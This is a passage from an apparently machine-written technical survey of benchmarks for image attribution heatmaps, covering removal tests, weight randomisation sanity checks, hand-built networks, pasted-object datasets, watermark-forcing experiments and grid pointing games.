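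The maps got by far the highest insertion scores in the comparison, yet they consisted of scattered fragments. To see how the network arrived at its high scores, Zhang and McMillan looked for the feature maps that support the prediction on the intact image. They switched off feature maps in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the probability most, until the probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with this set switched off:

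$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion AUC with the supporting feature maps off}}{\text{insertion AUC with everything on}}$$

If the restored pixels work through the same features as the whole image, ρ should be low. In a second test they ran the optimisation on a completely black image and checked whether the network then predicted the requested class. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ (lower is better) | Class produced from a black image |
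|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | Not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | Not tested |
| Optimised freely | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| Optimised with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |

The freely optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score without the features that had supported the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, meaning that the classifier reaches the same class from the partly hidden image by a different computation. The black image is the clearest evidence. It contains nothing to explain, so the optimiser must have drawn a pattern that triggers the class.

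ClipGrad, the paper's correction, blocks any step of the optimisation that would push an activation further from its value on the intact image. It removes most of the abnormal behaviour and most of the extra insertion score. The freely optimised maps also had the worst deletion score in the ImageNet comparison, so anyone who reported both scores would have seen a sign of the problem.

The experiment discredits a map's high insertion score when an optimiser fitted the map to that score. It is weaker evidence against the scores of ordinary methods, none of which had a ρ above 0.46 on either CNN. The ρ measure is also imperfect, because hiding part of an image always changes the computation somewhat, and there is no agreed value at which a map becomes unfaithful. On a transformer, the freely optimised maps scored 0.453 on a similar measure that hides patches, slightly better than two established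 methods.

Møller and colleagues defend optimising the curves. They argue that if one accepts the areas under them as a measure of faithfulness, the principled way to produce a faithful map is to optimise those areas directly, rather than invent a heuristic and hope it scores well. Their trained network, Ra-NEM, also has less freedom than a search on each image, because it has to predict the ranking in one pass.

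The team tested Ra-NEM on scores it was not trained for. ResNet-50's prediction changed after 16.8% of the image was removed in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24.2% in RISE's order and 31.3% in that of Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM's maps also changed least when the team added slight noise to the image. The first result is only partly independent of Ra-NEM's training, because it comes from another removal test, with a zero fill that was also used in training. The second shows that the maps are stable, but an unfaithful map can be stable too. Unlike ρ, neither check measures what happens inside the network, so neither shows whether Ra-NEM's high scores involve any rerouting.

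## Tests that randomise the network or set its weights by hand

Removal tests edit the image, so a bad score may come from the network's reaction to a strange picture rather than from the heatmap. Other tests leave the image unchanged and control the network's weights. An experimenter can replace the learned weights with random numbers and check whether the heatmap changes, or set the weights by hand to know in advance which pixels matter.

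### Replacing the learned weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from a minimal requirement. The weights hold everything a network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same when the weights become random can't help anyone to debug the network. Their main test works like this:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image on the trained network.
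2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one that computes the logits, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Work down through the network in the same way until every weight is random. For Inception v3, a large CNN trained on ImageNet, this takes 17 stages.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the network's trained weights were randomised, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' argument that Guided Backpropagation roughly copies the image. Randomising one layer at a time while keeping the others intact gave much the same results.

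For Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the result depends on the similarity measure. In their maps of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute values stayed high. But the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The reason is that both methods, with a baseline of zero, multiply something by the pixel value. Suppose an image has four pixels:

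| Pixel value | Gradient, trained network | Gradient, random network | Input×Gradient, trained | Input×Gradient, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | 10 | −10 |

The gradients differ at three of the four pixels, but the two maps have a rank correlation of 1 if we ignore the signs. The correlation is −0.2 with the signs included. A map of absolute values therefore largely shows the image.

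Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. The maps of Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. Convolution explains part of the resemblance. Take a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. For a pixel $p$ away from the border of the image, the gradient is

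$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q \, w_{pq}$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3 × 3 block of positions around the pixel, $w_{pq}$ is the filter weight that multiplies the pixel when the filter is centred on $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at $q$ lets the signal through and 0 if it blocks it. Within a uniform area, every pixel has the same pattern of open and closed ReLUs around it, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. The map shows outlines even if the filter is random.

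### Training on shuffled labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the data. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into separate patches. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but most of a handwritten digit still had positive scores. The Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to recognise.

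This result is harder to interpret than the first one. Handwritten digits have blank backgrounds, so a network that memorises false labels can use only the digit itself. A faithful map of that network should also highlight the digit, though perhaps different parts of it.

### What a pass is worth

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues against ranking attribution methods by their scores on weight randomisation tests, because the scores reward noisy maps. A heatmap of random numbers, redrawn at each stage of the test, would change completely every time and pass perfectly. Smooth maps are at a disadvantage because two unrelated maps, each with one broad bright patch, can easily overlap by chance.

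The paper's other argument is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Feature maps in those layers that responded strongly to the bird still do, and they are still likely to have a large effect on the output, even if the weights above them are random. A faithful attribution map of the partly randomised network may therefore resemble the original.

Whether a method passes can also depend on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues' measures included SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, yet Grad-CAM is counted as passing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to the maps of a new transformer and found higher similarity when measured by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves,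 than by rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, since a noisy map would also have had low similarity.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined ten ways of scoring heatmaps for satellite and aerial images. The randomisation tests and robustness measures gave more stable results than the measures of faithfulness, location and complexity, although a stable test can still reward the wrong maps.

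*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task, and proposed a version that controls for both. Each image contains two objects, for example a shape and a digit. One network learns to name the shape, another the digit, and a third has random weights. A good heatmap should highlight whichever object determines the label and look different for the random network. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the paper concludes that sanity checks give no reason to prefer one over the other.

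The earlier failure still counts despite this result. The shape network and the digit network have learned to ignore part of the picture, and Guided Backpropagation's maps evidently reflect a difference that large. In a photograph of a single bird, the maps of a trained and a random network can look alike because there is little besides the bird to highlight. But in Nie and colleagues' experiments on ordinary photographs, Guided Backpropagation's maps also hardly changed between target classes.

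### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that methods for explaining AI need statistical checks too. An explanation is an estimate, so researchers should check how often the same procedure would give an equally good result on a network that has learned nothing.

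To answer this, one chooses a score $T$ for the quality of an explanation, computes it for the trained network, and computes it again for $B$ networks with random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \geq T}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained one, since 1/21 is about 0.048. One can also randomise single blocks or use partly trained networks, but each of these options tests something different.

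The paper tried this on language models. Small classifiers that predicted a text's sentiment from BERT's activations beat random guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers that used the activations of 100 random copies of BERT.

For heatmaps, the paper suggests using the correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions as $T$. This resolves the objection about noise, because a map of random numbers has a correlation near zero on both trained and random networks.

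However, the formula as written is flawed when applied to heatmaps, because it scores each random network's map against that network's own responses. A perfectly faithful method would have a correlation of 1 on every network, trained or random, and so would get a p-value of 1, the worst possible result. The test would work better if it scored all the maps against the trained network's responses. Maps from random networks should then score lower, unless the method ignores the weights.

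### A trained network that ignored half of the evidence

Randomisation tests don't show which pixels a heatmap should highlight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, make this known by designing both the images and the network. They argue that designing the images alone is not enough, because a network can be perfectly accurate without using all the features the designer planted (the Rashomon effect).

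To demonstrate this, they trained a network on just two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other showed a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly. They then split each image in two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network still classified both edge objects correctly, but it got only one of the two central objects right, which is chance, so it had learned to use the edge objects alone. Under a benchmark that counted both objects as relevant, a heatmap that faithfully highlighted only the edge object would have received a lower score.

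Training on two images is an extreme case, and larger, more varied datasets constrain a network more. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but does not measure how often.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

Zhang and colleagues' main network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. It is an ordinary CNN, except that they calculated the weights instead of training them. The first building block checks whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

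$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

For $i = 126$, this gives 0 if $x$ is 126, and 1 if $x$ is 127 or more. Subtracting two such blocks gives a detector for a single number:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

With $N = 127$, the result is 1 − 0 = 1 for 127, 1 − 1 = 0 for 128, and 0 − 0 = 0 for 126. A colour detector combines three of these, one each for red, green and blue:

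$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly this colour gives 3 − 2 = 1. If one channel is off by a single level, the result is 2 − 2 = 0.

The next layers count the detected pixels. In the simplest version, all the filter weights are 1 and the filters don't overlap, so a 3 × 3 filter followed by a 2 × 2 filter adds up a 6 × 6 grid. Because trained networks don't have uniform weights, the main version uses several filters with irregular weights, which a second layer combines so that every pixel still counts exactly once. The count for each colour is that colour's logit.

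The network also has a built-in fault that imitates how trained networks respond to unfamiliar input. If a pixel is neither a target colour nor the background colour, extra channels switch on and feed into the counter through random connections.

A second network in the same work counts white pixels and returns the remainder after division by 30. For 100 white pixels, it computes 100, 70, 40, 10 and 0, takes the differences 30, 30, 30 and 10, deletes every 30, and returns 10. This hand-built network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. That is a realistic size for a small CNN, since the conventional ResNet-8 has 10 layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

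### The signed ground truth

The test images for the colour network show four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, (20, 20, 20). Pixels of the winning colour get a ground-truth score of 1, pixels of the other colours get −1, and background pixels get 0. The negative scores follow from softmax, since adding pixels of another colour lowers the winning colour's probability.

The scores have the right signs for the probability, but their equal sizes are a simplification. Suppose the three largest colours have 110, 100 and 50 pixels. The winner's probability is then 0.99995, and almost all of the remainder belongs to the second colour, so a pixel of the third colour has practically no effect. The winner's logit is just the count of its own pixels, so pixels of the rival colours should score 0 for the logit. Occlusion explains the logit in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so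 comparing its scores with the negative ones counts correct zeros as errors.

With $a_j$ for the attribution of pixel $j$ and $g_j$ for its true score, they measure

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

Precision is the share of the map that lies on relevant pixels, and recall is low if the map misses relevant pixels or gives them weak scores. A method passes if the F1 score, which combines the two, is at least 0.5.

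| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | True baseline, (20, 20, 20) | Pass |
| | Black baseline, (0, 0, 0) | Fail |
| LIME | Segments from SAM, a large trained segmentation model | Pass |
| | Segments from Quickshift | Pass |
| | Segments from Felzenszwalb's algorithm | Fail |
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring signs | Pass |
| | Positive or negative pixels only | Fail |
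| Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation, IBA | Positive pixels only | Pass |

With a black baseline, which looks almost the same as dark grey to a person, Integrated Gradients gives random positive and negative scores all over the background. The background now differs from the baseline, so it can receive a score, and black is not a colour the network was built to recognise, so it activates the extra channels. The designers of this experiment know the true baseline, but nobody knows it for a trained network, and there may not be one. Users can therefore infer little from the pass about how Integrated Gradients will do on their own networks.

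LIME's result depends on how cleanly the segments separate the coloured patches from the background. LIME with Quickshift passes, but would fail if the pass mark were 0.6. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, finds the relevant pixels but often gives neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs. Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation and IBA (which restricts the information that passes through an inner layer) produce coarse maps with no negative scores, so the team gave them an easier test, comparing their maps with a blurred map of the positive pixels only.

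### Checking the removal scores against a known answer

A known answer can also be used to check other tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by F1 score, then by insertion, deletion and a third removal score called Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N removes N random pixels, records how much the output changes, repeats this 100 times, and correlates the changes with the summed attributions of the removed pixels. All three tests replaced removed pixels with black, a colour the network wasn't set up to recognise.

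They report rank correlations with the true ranking for two networks, one that responds unpredictably to unseen colours and one that does not. Recalculating the correlations from the ranks printed in the appendix gives different values:

| Removal score | Unpredictable: reported | Unpredictable: recalculated | Predictable: reported | Predictable: recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
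| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Both versions suggest that removal scores agree less with the truth when the network reacts unpredictably to the fill, which fits the much larger experiments by Hooker and colleagues and by Picard and colleagues. But the experiment is weak evidence for the size of the effect. It covers only eight methods, and the true ranking uses only the positive pixels for the first network but all relevant pixels for the second. According to the appendix, the second network also still has the extra channels, and the main difference is that its counter has uniform weights.

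### Logic gates in a CNN

The colour network treats every relevant pixel alike. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a CNN with a more graded answer. Its images contain small patterns of 6 × 6 pixels, each with up to four parts. Filters in the first layer detect the parts, and later layers combine them with logic gates. The activations stay between 0 and 1, so one unit with suitable weights can act as a gate:

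| Gate | Weights | Constant | Output for inputs 1, 1 | Output for inputs 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 (cut off from 2) | 1 |

A NOT gate has one input with weight −1 and a constant of 1. Classes are logical statements about which patterns appear where, such as "this pattern in the second or third position, but not in both".

The test computes its ground truth by working back from the class score to the pixels. An AND gate passes its full influence to both inputs, and an OR gate divides its influence between the inputs that are active. These rules mix two definitions of a contribution. When both inputs are active, scoring each by the effect of removing it gives 1 for AND and 0 for OR, while Shapley values give each input ½ for both gates. The ground truth therefore follows removal for AND and Shapley values for OR. A method that followed either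 definition consistently would lose points, even though the network's workings are fully known.

Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad did fairly well on pixels that raise the class score, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.77. On pixels that lower it, their precision dropped to 0.44 and 0.47. Guided Backpropagation can therefore score well against a known answer, at least on pixels that raise the class score, even though it fails the randomisation test.

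Brandt and colleagues concede that a trained network would be more realistic, but they prefer to set the weights by hand because they think this is easier than designing training images that force a network to use certain pixels.

### Do results on hand-built networks carry over?

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this question by running the same tests on hand-built and trained networks. They based their approach on unit tests in software engineering, which each check one small function. Each hand-built network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum, a logical OR, or a feature that cancels another. As a medical example of cancellation, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a drug against fever. These networks process tables of numbers, not images.

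The values below are mean squared errors against the ground truth, so lower is better:

| Method | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained | OR, hand-built | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
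| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

The methods rank similarly on hand-built and trained networks, but their errors differ in size. In the hand-built cancellation network, the cancelling feature switches a ReLU off, so the gradient is zero and both features score zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the same behaviour over several units, some of which stay active. On the OR task, the error of Input×Gradient is about fifty times as large on the hand-built network as on the trained one. The hand-built networks evidently exaggerate some faults of gradient methods. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the trained networks made small mistakes and may not have computed exactly the intended function.

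Similarly, the output of AttributionLab's colour detector drops from 1 to 0 if one channel changes by a single level out of 255, whereas a trained network would probably respond more gradually.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an attribution method usually claims to work on any network of a certain kind, so a single network on which it fails refutes the claim. They don't treat a pass as proof that the method works elsewhere. This is a good argument when the correct answer is beyond dispute. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, some features add the same amount to every logit, so they can't affect the probabilities and should score zero under any reasonable definition. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the library Captum, had an error of 62.9 on the hand-built network because Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero.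 On the trained network the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so nobody would have noticed the fault there.

The argument is weaker when the failure depends on a contested definition, as with the OR gates, or on a setting such as the baseline. The scores are also a poor basis for choosing between two methods that both pass, because the size of an error depends heavily on how the designer built the network.

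### Keeping the trained network and measuring its responses

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, control only the data. They train a network on computer-drawn birds, remove one part of a bird at a time, such as the beak or the wings, and record how much the output changes. That change is the ground truth for the part:

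$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j)$$

If the network ignores the beak, the beak's true score is zero, so the Rashomon effect isn't a problem. The network doesn't have to be accurate either, because the ground truth describes its actual behaviour. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the edited images resemble those used in training.

| Benchmark | Network | Source of the correct answer |
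|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Hand-built CNN | Known from the weights: 1, −1 or 0 for each pixel |
| Brandt and colleagues | Hand-built CNN | Worked back through logic gates |
| Lee and colleagues | Hand-built for tables, trained for images | Mostly replacing features with a baseline; for images, the outline of the shape |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Trained | Change in output when a part disappears |

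The image experiment compared six attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using silhouettes of birds from 47 classes. On a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical maps, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients came first with 0.380, the plain gradient scored 0.378, and LIME came last with 0.293. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation across images, which was as high as 0.43 for the leading methods. On a second measure, of whether a map ranks relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.932 and KernelSHAP second with 0.848, while the other four scored between 0.50 and 0.57, close to chance. LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into segments that separate the bird from the background, which is enough to do well on the second measure without identifying the right part of the bird.

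The ground truth shares a flaw with IDSDS. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough for the network to recognise a bird, both get a true score of zero.

For tables of numbers, the framework lowers a feature by one hundredth of its range instead of removing it. The plain gradient then reached an overlap of 0.980 with the ground truth, against 0.642 for Integrated Gradients. Such a small step measures the slope of the function at the input, which is what the gradient computes.

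## Benchmarks made by pasting and editing photographs

Experimenters know which inputs a hand-built network uses, but nobody uses these networks to classify photographs. They can test heatmaps on ordinary trained networks by editing the photographs before training, for example by pasting in a dog or stamping a watermark on the photographs in one class. They then know where the edit is, but still have to find out whether the network uses it.

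### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM. They cut objects out of photos in the MS-COCO collection, following outlines that people had drawn, and pasted them into scenes from another collection, MiniPlaces. There are ten object classes, such as backpack, bird and dog, and ten scene classes, such as bamboo forest and bedroom. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000. The object is between a third and half the size of the scene and is placed at a random position. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained an object from any of the ten classes.

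Every image has two labels, so Yang and Kim could train two networks on the same pictures, one to name the object and one to name the scene. They then checked what each network depended on:

| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

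Removing the object lowers the object network's accuracy to about chance, which is 10% with ten classes, but slightly raises the scene network's accuracy. The object therefore matters far more to the object network than to the scene network, although these figures don't measure how much any single pixel matters. A faithful attribution method should give an object such as a dog a higher score when explaining the object network than when explaining the scene network.

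Yang and Kim also tried to vary the importance of a feature gradually. They trained ten more scene networks, pasting a dog into every image of one scene class for the first, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies the scene if it appears only in bamboo forests, but is useless for telling scenes apart once it appears in every class. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the first network, and from 95% to 93% for the last. The drop stayed between 14 and 21 percentage points as long as the dog appeared in at most six classes, and almost vanished from seven onwards, so the series distinguishes two levels of importance better than ten.

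### BAM's three scores

All three scores use $g_c(f, x)$, the average attribution in the object's region $c$, computed after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 and discarding negative values.

The model contrast score compares the two networks. With $G_c$ for the average of $g_c$ over correctly classified images,

$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_{\text{object}}) - G_c(f_{\text{scene}})$$

A high score is good. The scene network alone would not be enough, because a map of zeros would also give the dog low attribution.

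The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which the region scores lower with the object than without it. Choosing the region at random gives about 50%.

The input independence rate needs an object that has no effect on the output. Yang and Kim start from the pixels of a dog and adjust them by gradient descent until adding the dog, $\delta$, leaves the logits almost unchanged:

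$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert - \eta \lVert \delta \rVert + \text{terms that keep } \delta \text{ natural-looking}$$

The second term keeps the dog from fading. In one example, the logits moved by 0.2, compared with a total length of 31.9, and the dog was still clearly visible. The rate is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the region's score by less than 10%.

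Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. The plain gradient did well on the two input scores but showed little contrast between the networks. Guided Backpropagation drew the edges of the dog no matter how useful the dog was. The results on the third score were the most worrying. In over 80% of the images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave much higher attribution to the functionless dog than to the scene it covered. Yang and Kim partly blame multiplying by the pixel values, as Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients do.

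The third score may penalise faithful maps. The optimiser can keep the logits constant by making positive and negative contributions inside the dog cancel out. A faithful map would then contain new positive scores, which the test would count as a mistake because it ignores negative scores. The model contrast score doesn't rely on an optimised dog, so it is better evidence.

### Forcing a network to use the edit

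Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a scene network can always classify by the background, even when a pasted object also predicts the class. BAM's own figures partly bear this out, since the network that could have relied on the dog still recognised 78% of bamboo forests without it. Their procedure takes the alternative away:

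1. Take photographs of two classes. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. The original content now predicts the new label with an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$.
2. Edit the photographs according to the new label, for example by stamping a watermark on the positive ones.
3. Train a network. If its test accuracy is clearly above the limit, it must be using the edit.
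4. Compute the heatmap, and measure what share of the absolute attribution falls on the region that the edit can affect.

With $r = 0.5$, the photographs contain no information about the label, so a classifier that ignores the watermark has a chance below $10^{-43}$ of getting at least 95% of 200 test images right.

The region in step 4 has to include every place where an edit could have been made. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, in which case a map that highlights that edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks, including BAM, often count such a map as wrong.

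They trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$ on pairs of easily confused bird species, using watermarks, blur, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the edited region. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image, or 1.7 times what a uniform map would give. The methods detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people need heatmaps most for artefacts they can't easily see.

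The 69% may understate how faithful the maps were. A network can detect that a region is unusually bright by comparing it with the rest of the photograph. The rest is then a suppressor variable, but the test counts any attribution there as an error. Watermarks are a fairer test because a network can recognise them without using the rest of the photograph.

For values of $r$ above 0.5, the original content is useful too, so the edit no longer deserves all the credit. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to work out how much it should get. A perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with the edit, at most $r$ with the original content alone, and 0.5 with neither. The edit's share of the improvement over guessing is therefore at least

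$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big]}{1 - 0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

With $r = 0.8$, the edit should get at least 70%. Across 120 networks, SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as they should, but its scores for the other edits showed no such trend. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's because SHAP divides up the output for one image, while the formula divides up accuracy over the whole dataset.

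### Rules that involve several objects

BAM and the bird photographs each use one planted feature. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) examines what happens when a network has to combine several. Its benchmark, SMERF, mostly uses drawn images, though a later experiment uses photographs as backgrounds. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and contains up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. This gives twelve combinations.

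The labels follow one of seven rules. Two are simple, such as "is the large box there?". Five are complex, such as "are both boxes there?" or "if the large box is there, check for the small one; otherwise read the letter". After training the network, the team tests it on new images of every combination. Many of these images differ in a single object, so the results show whether the network has learned the intended rule. A heatmap succeeds if more than half of its attribution falls on the objects that matter under that rule.

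Most methods succeeded on average on the simple rules, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule was the only method that succeeded on every combination for both simple rules. Adding irrelevant objects made the maps worse even when the rule stayed the same. No method succeeded on every combination for any complex rule, except one version of LRP on the "both boxes" rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted practically every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

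Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst combinations, every method scored far below one half, even on the simple rules.

Some failures on complex rules depend on how one defines a correct map. Under the conditional rule above, the answer for an image with the large box and the letter A is 0 because the small box is missing. In SMERF, the correct map highlights the large box. If we removed that box, the network would use the A instead, which also gives 0. A method that measures the effect of removal could therefore assign almost no importance to the large box and still be faithful.

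### Photographs in a grid

Another way to control the evidence is to leave the photographs intact and place several side by side. In the grid pointing game, each photograph in an $n \times n$ grid shows a different class. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, define its score as the share of positive attribution that lands on the right photograph. With $T_i$ for the total positive attribution on photograph $i$, the score is

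$$L_i = \frac{T_i}{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_{n^2}}$$

A map that spreads attribution evenly over four photographs scores 0.25. The benchmark uses only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so each should contain little evidence for the other classes.

This precaution sometimes fails. In one grid with two kinds of dog, the dog in one corner affected the logit for the dog in the opposite corner, so a map that highlighted both may have been right. Rao and colleagues therefore designed DiFull, a version of the test that runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own final layer, so the other photographs can't affect its score. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

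Only one corner could influence the score, but Grad-CAM highlighted both because it applies its averaged gradient to the disconnected corner too. LayerCAM avoided this error because it doesn't average the gradient. The backpropagation methods, even Guided Backpropagation, were nearly perfect, but this is weak evidence of their quality because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero.

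On ordinary grids, the order was reversed. Grad-CAM did well, while the positive scores of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. However, Grad-CAM normally explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, which is an easier task. All three methods did about equally well when Rao and colleagues applied them to that layer.

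Blurring also helped. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM after the team smoothed its pixel-level maps with a filter 257 pixels wide, on a grid of 448 × 448 pixels. Much of the apparent noise in these maps evidently consists of positive and negative scores that cancel over a larger area. Such a wide filter also destroys all fine detail, but this doesn't lower the score on the grid test, which only checks which photograph the attribution falls on.

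Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, use mosaics of four photographs, two from the target class and two from other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution on the two target photographs, so chance is 0.5. These are the averages for ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | LRP | LIME | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
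|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.504 | 0.497 |
| MAMe (artworks) | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.794 | 0.687 | 0.608 | 0.526 |
| MIT67 (indoor scenes) | 0.925 | 0.916 | Not tested | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.568 |
| ImageNet | 0.879 | 0.881 | Not tested | 0.689 | 0.608 | 0.583 |

Grad-CAM's Focus depends on what the network has learned. It averaged 0.94 on a VGG16 trained to recognise cats and dogs, and 0.49 on one with random weights. The scores of Integrated Gradients look close to random, but its maps may still contain useful information. Rao and colleagues' blur also improved its grid scores on ResNet-18. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends Focus to negative attributions, which the original score ignores, and adds other metrics from classification, though these apply only to methods that produce signed maps.

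A low Focus can also come from the network. In a mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's map for "peacock" scored only 0.494 because it highlighted the round scale on an iguana's jowl. The scale resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers, so the network may well have counted it as evidence. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to look for biases in the network, but they also mean that a method can score low even when it correctly shows what the network used.

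### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

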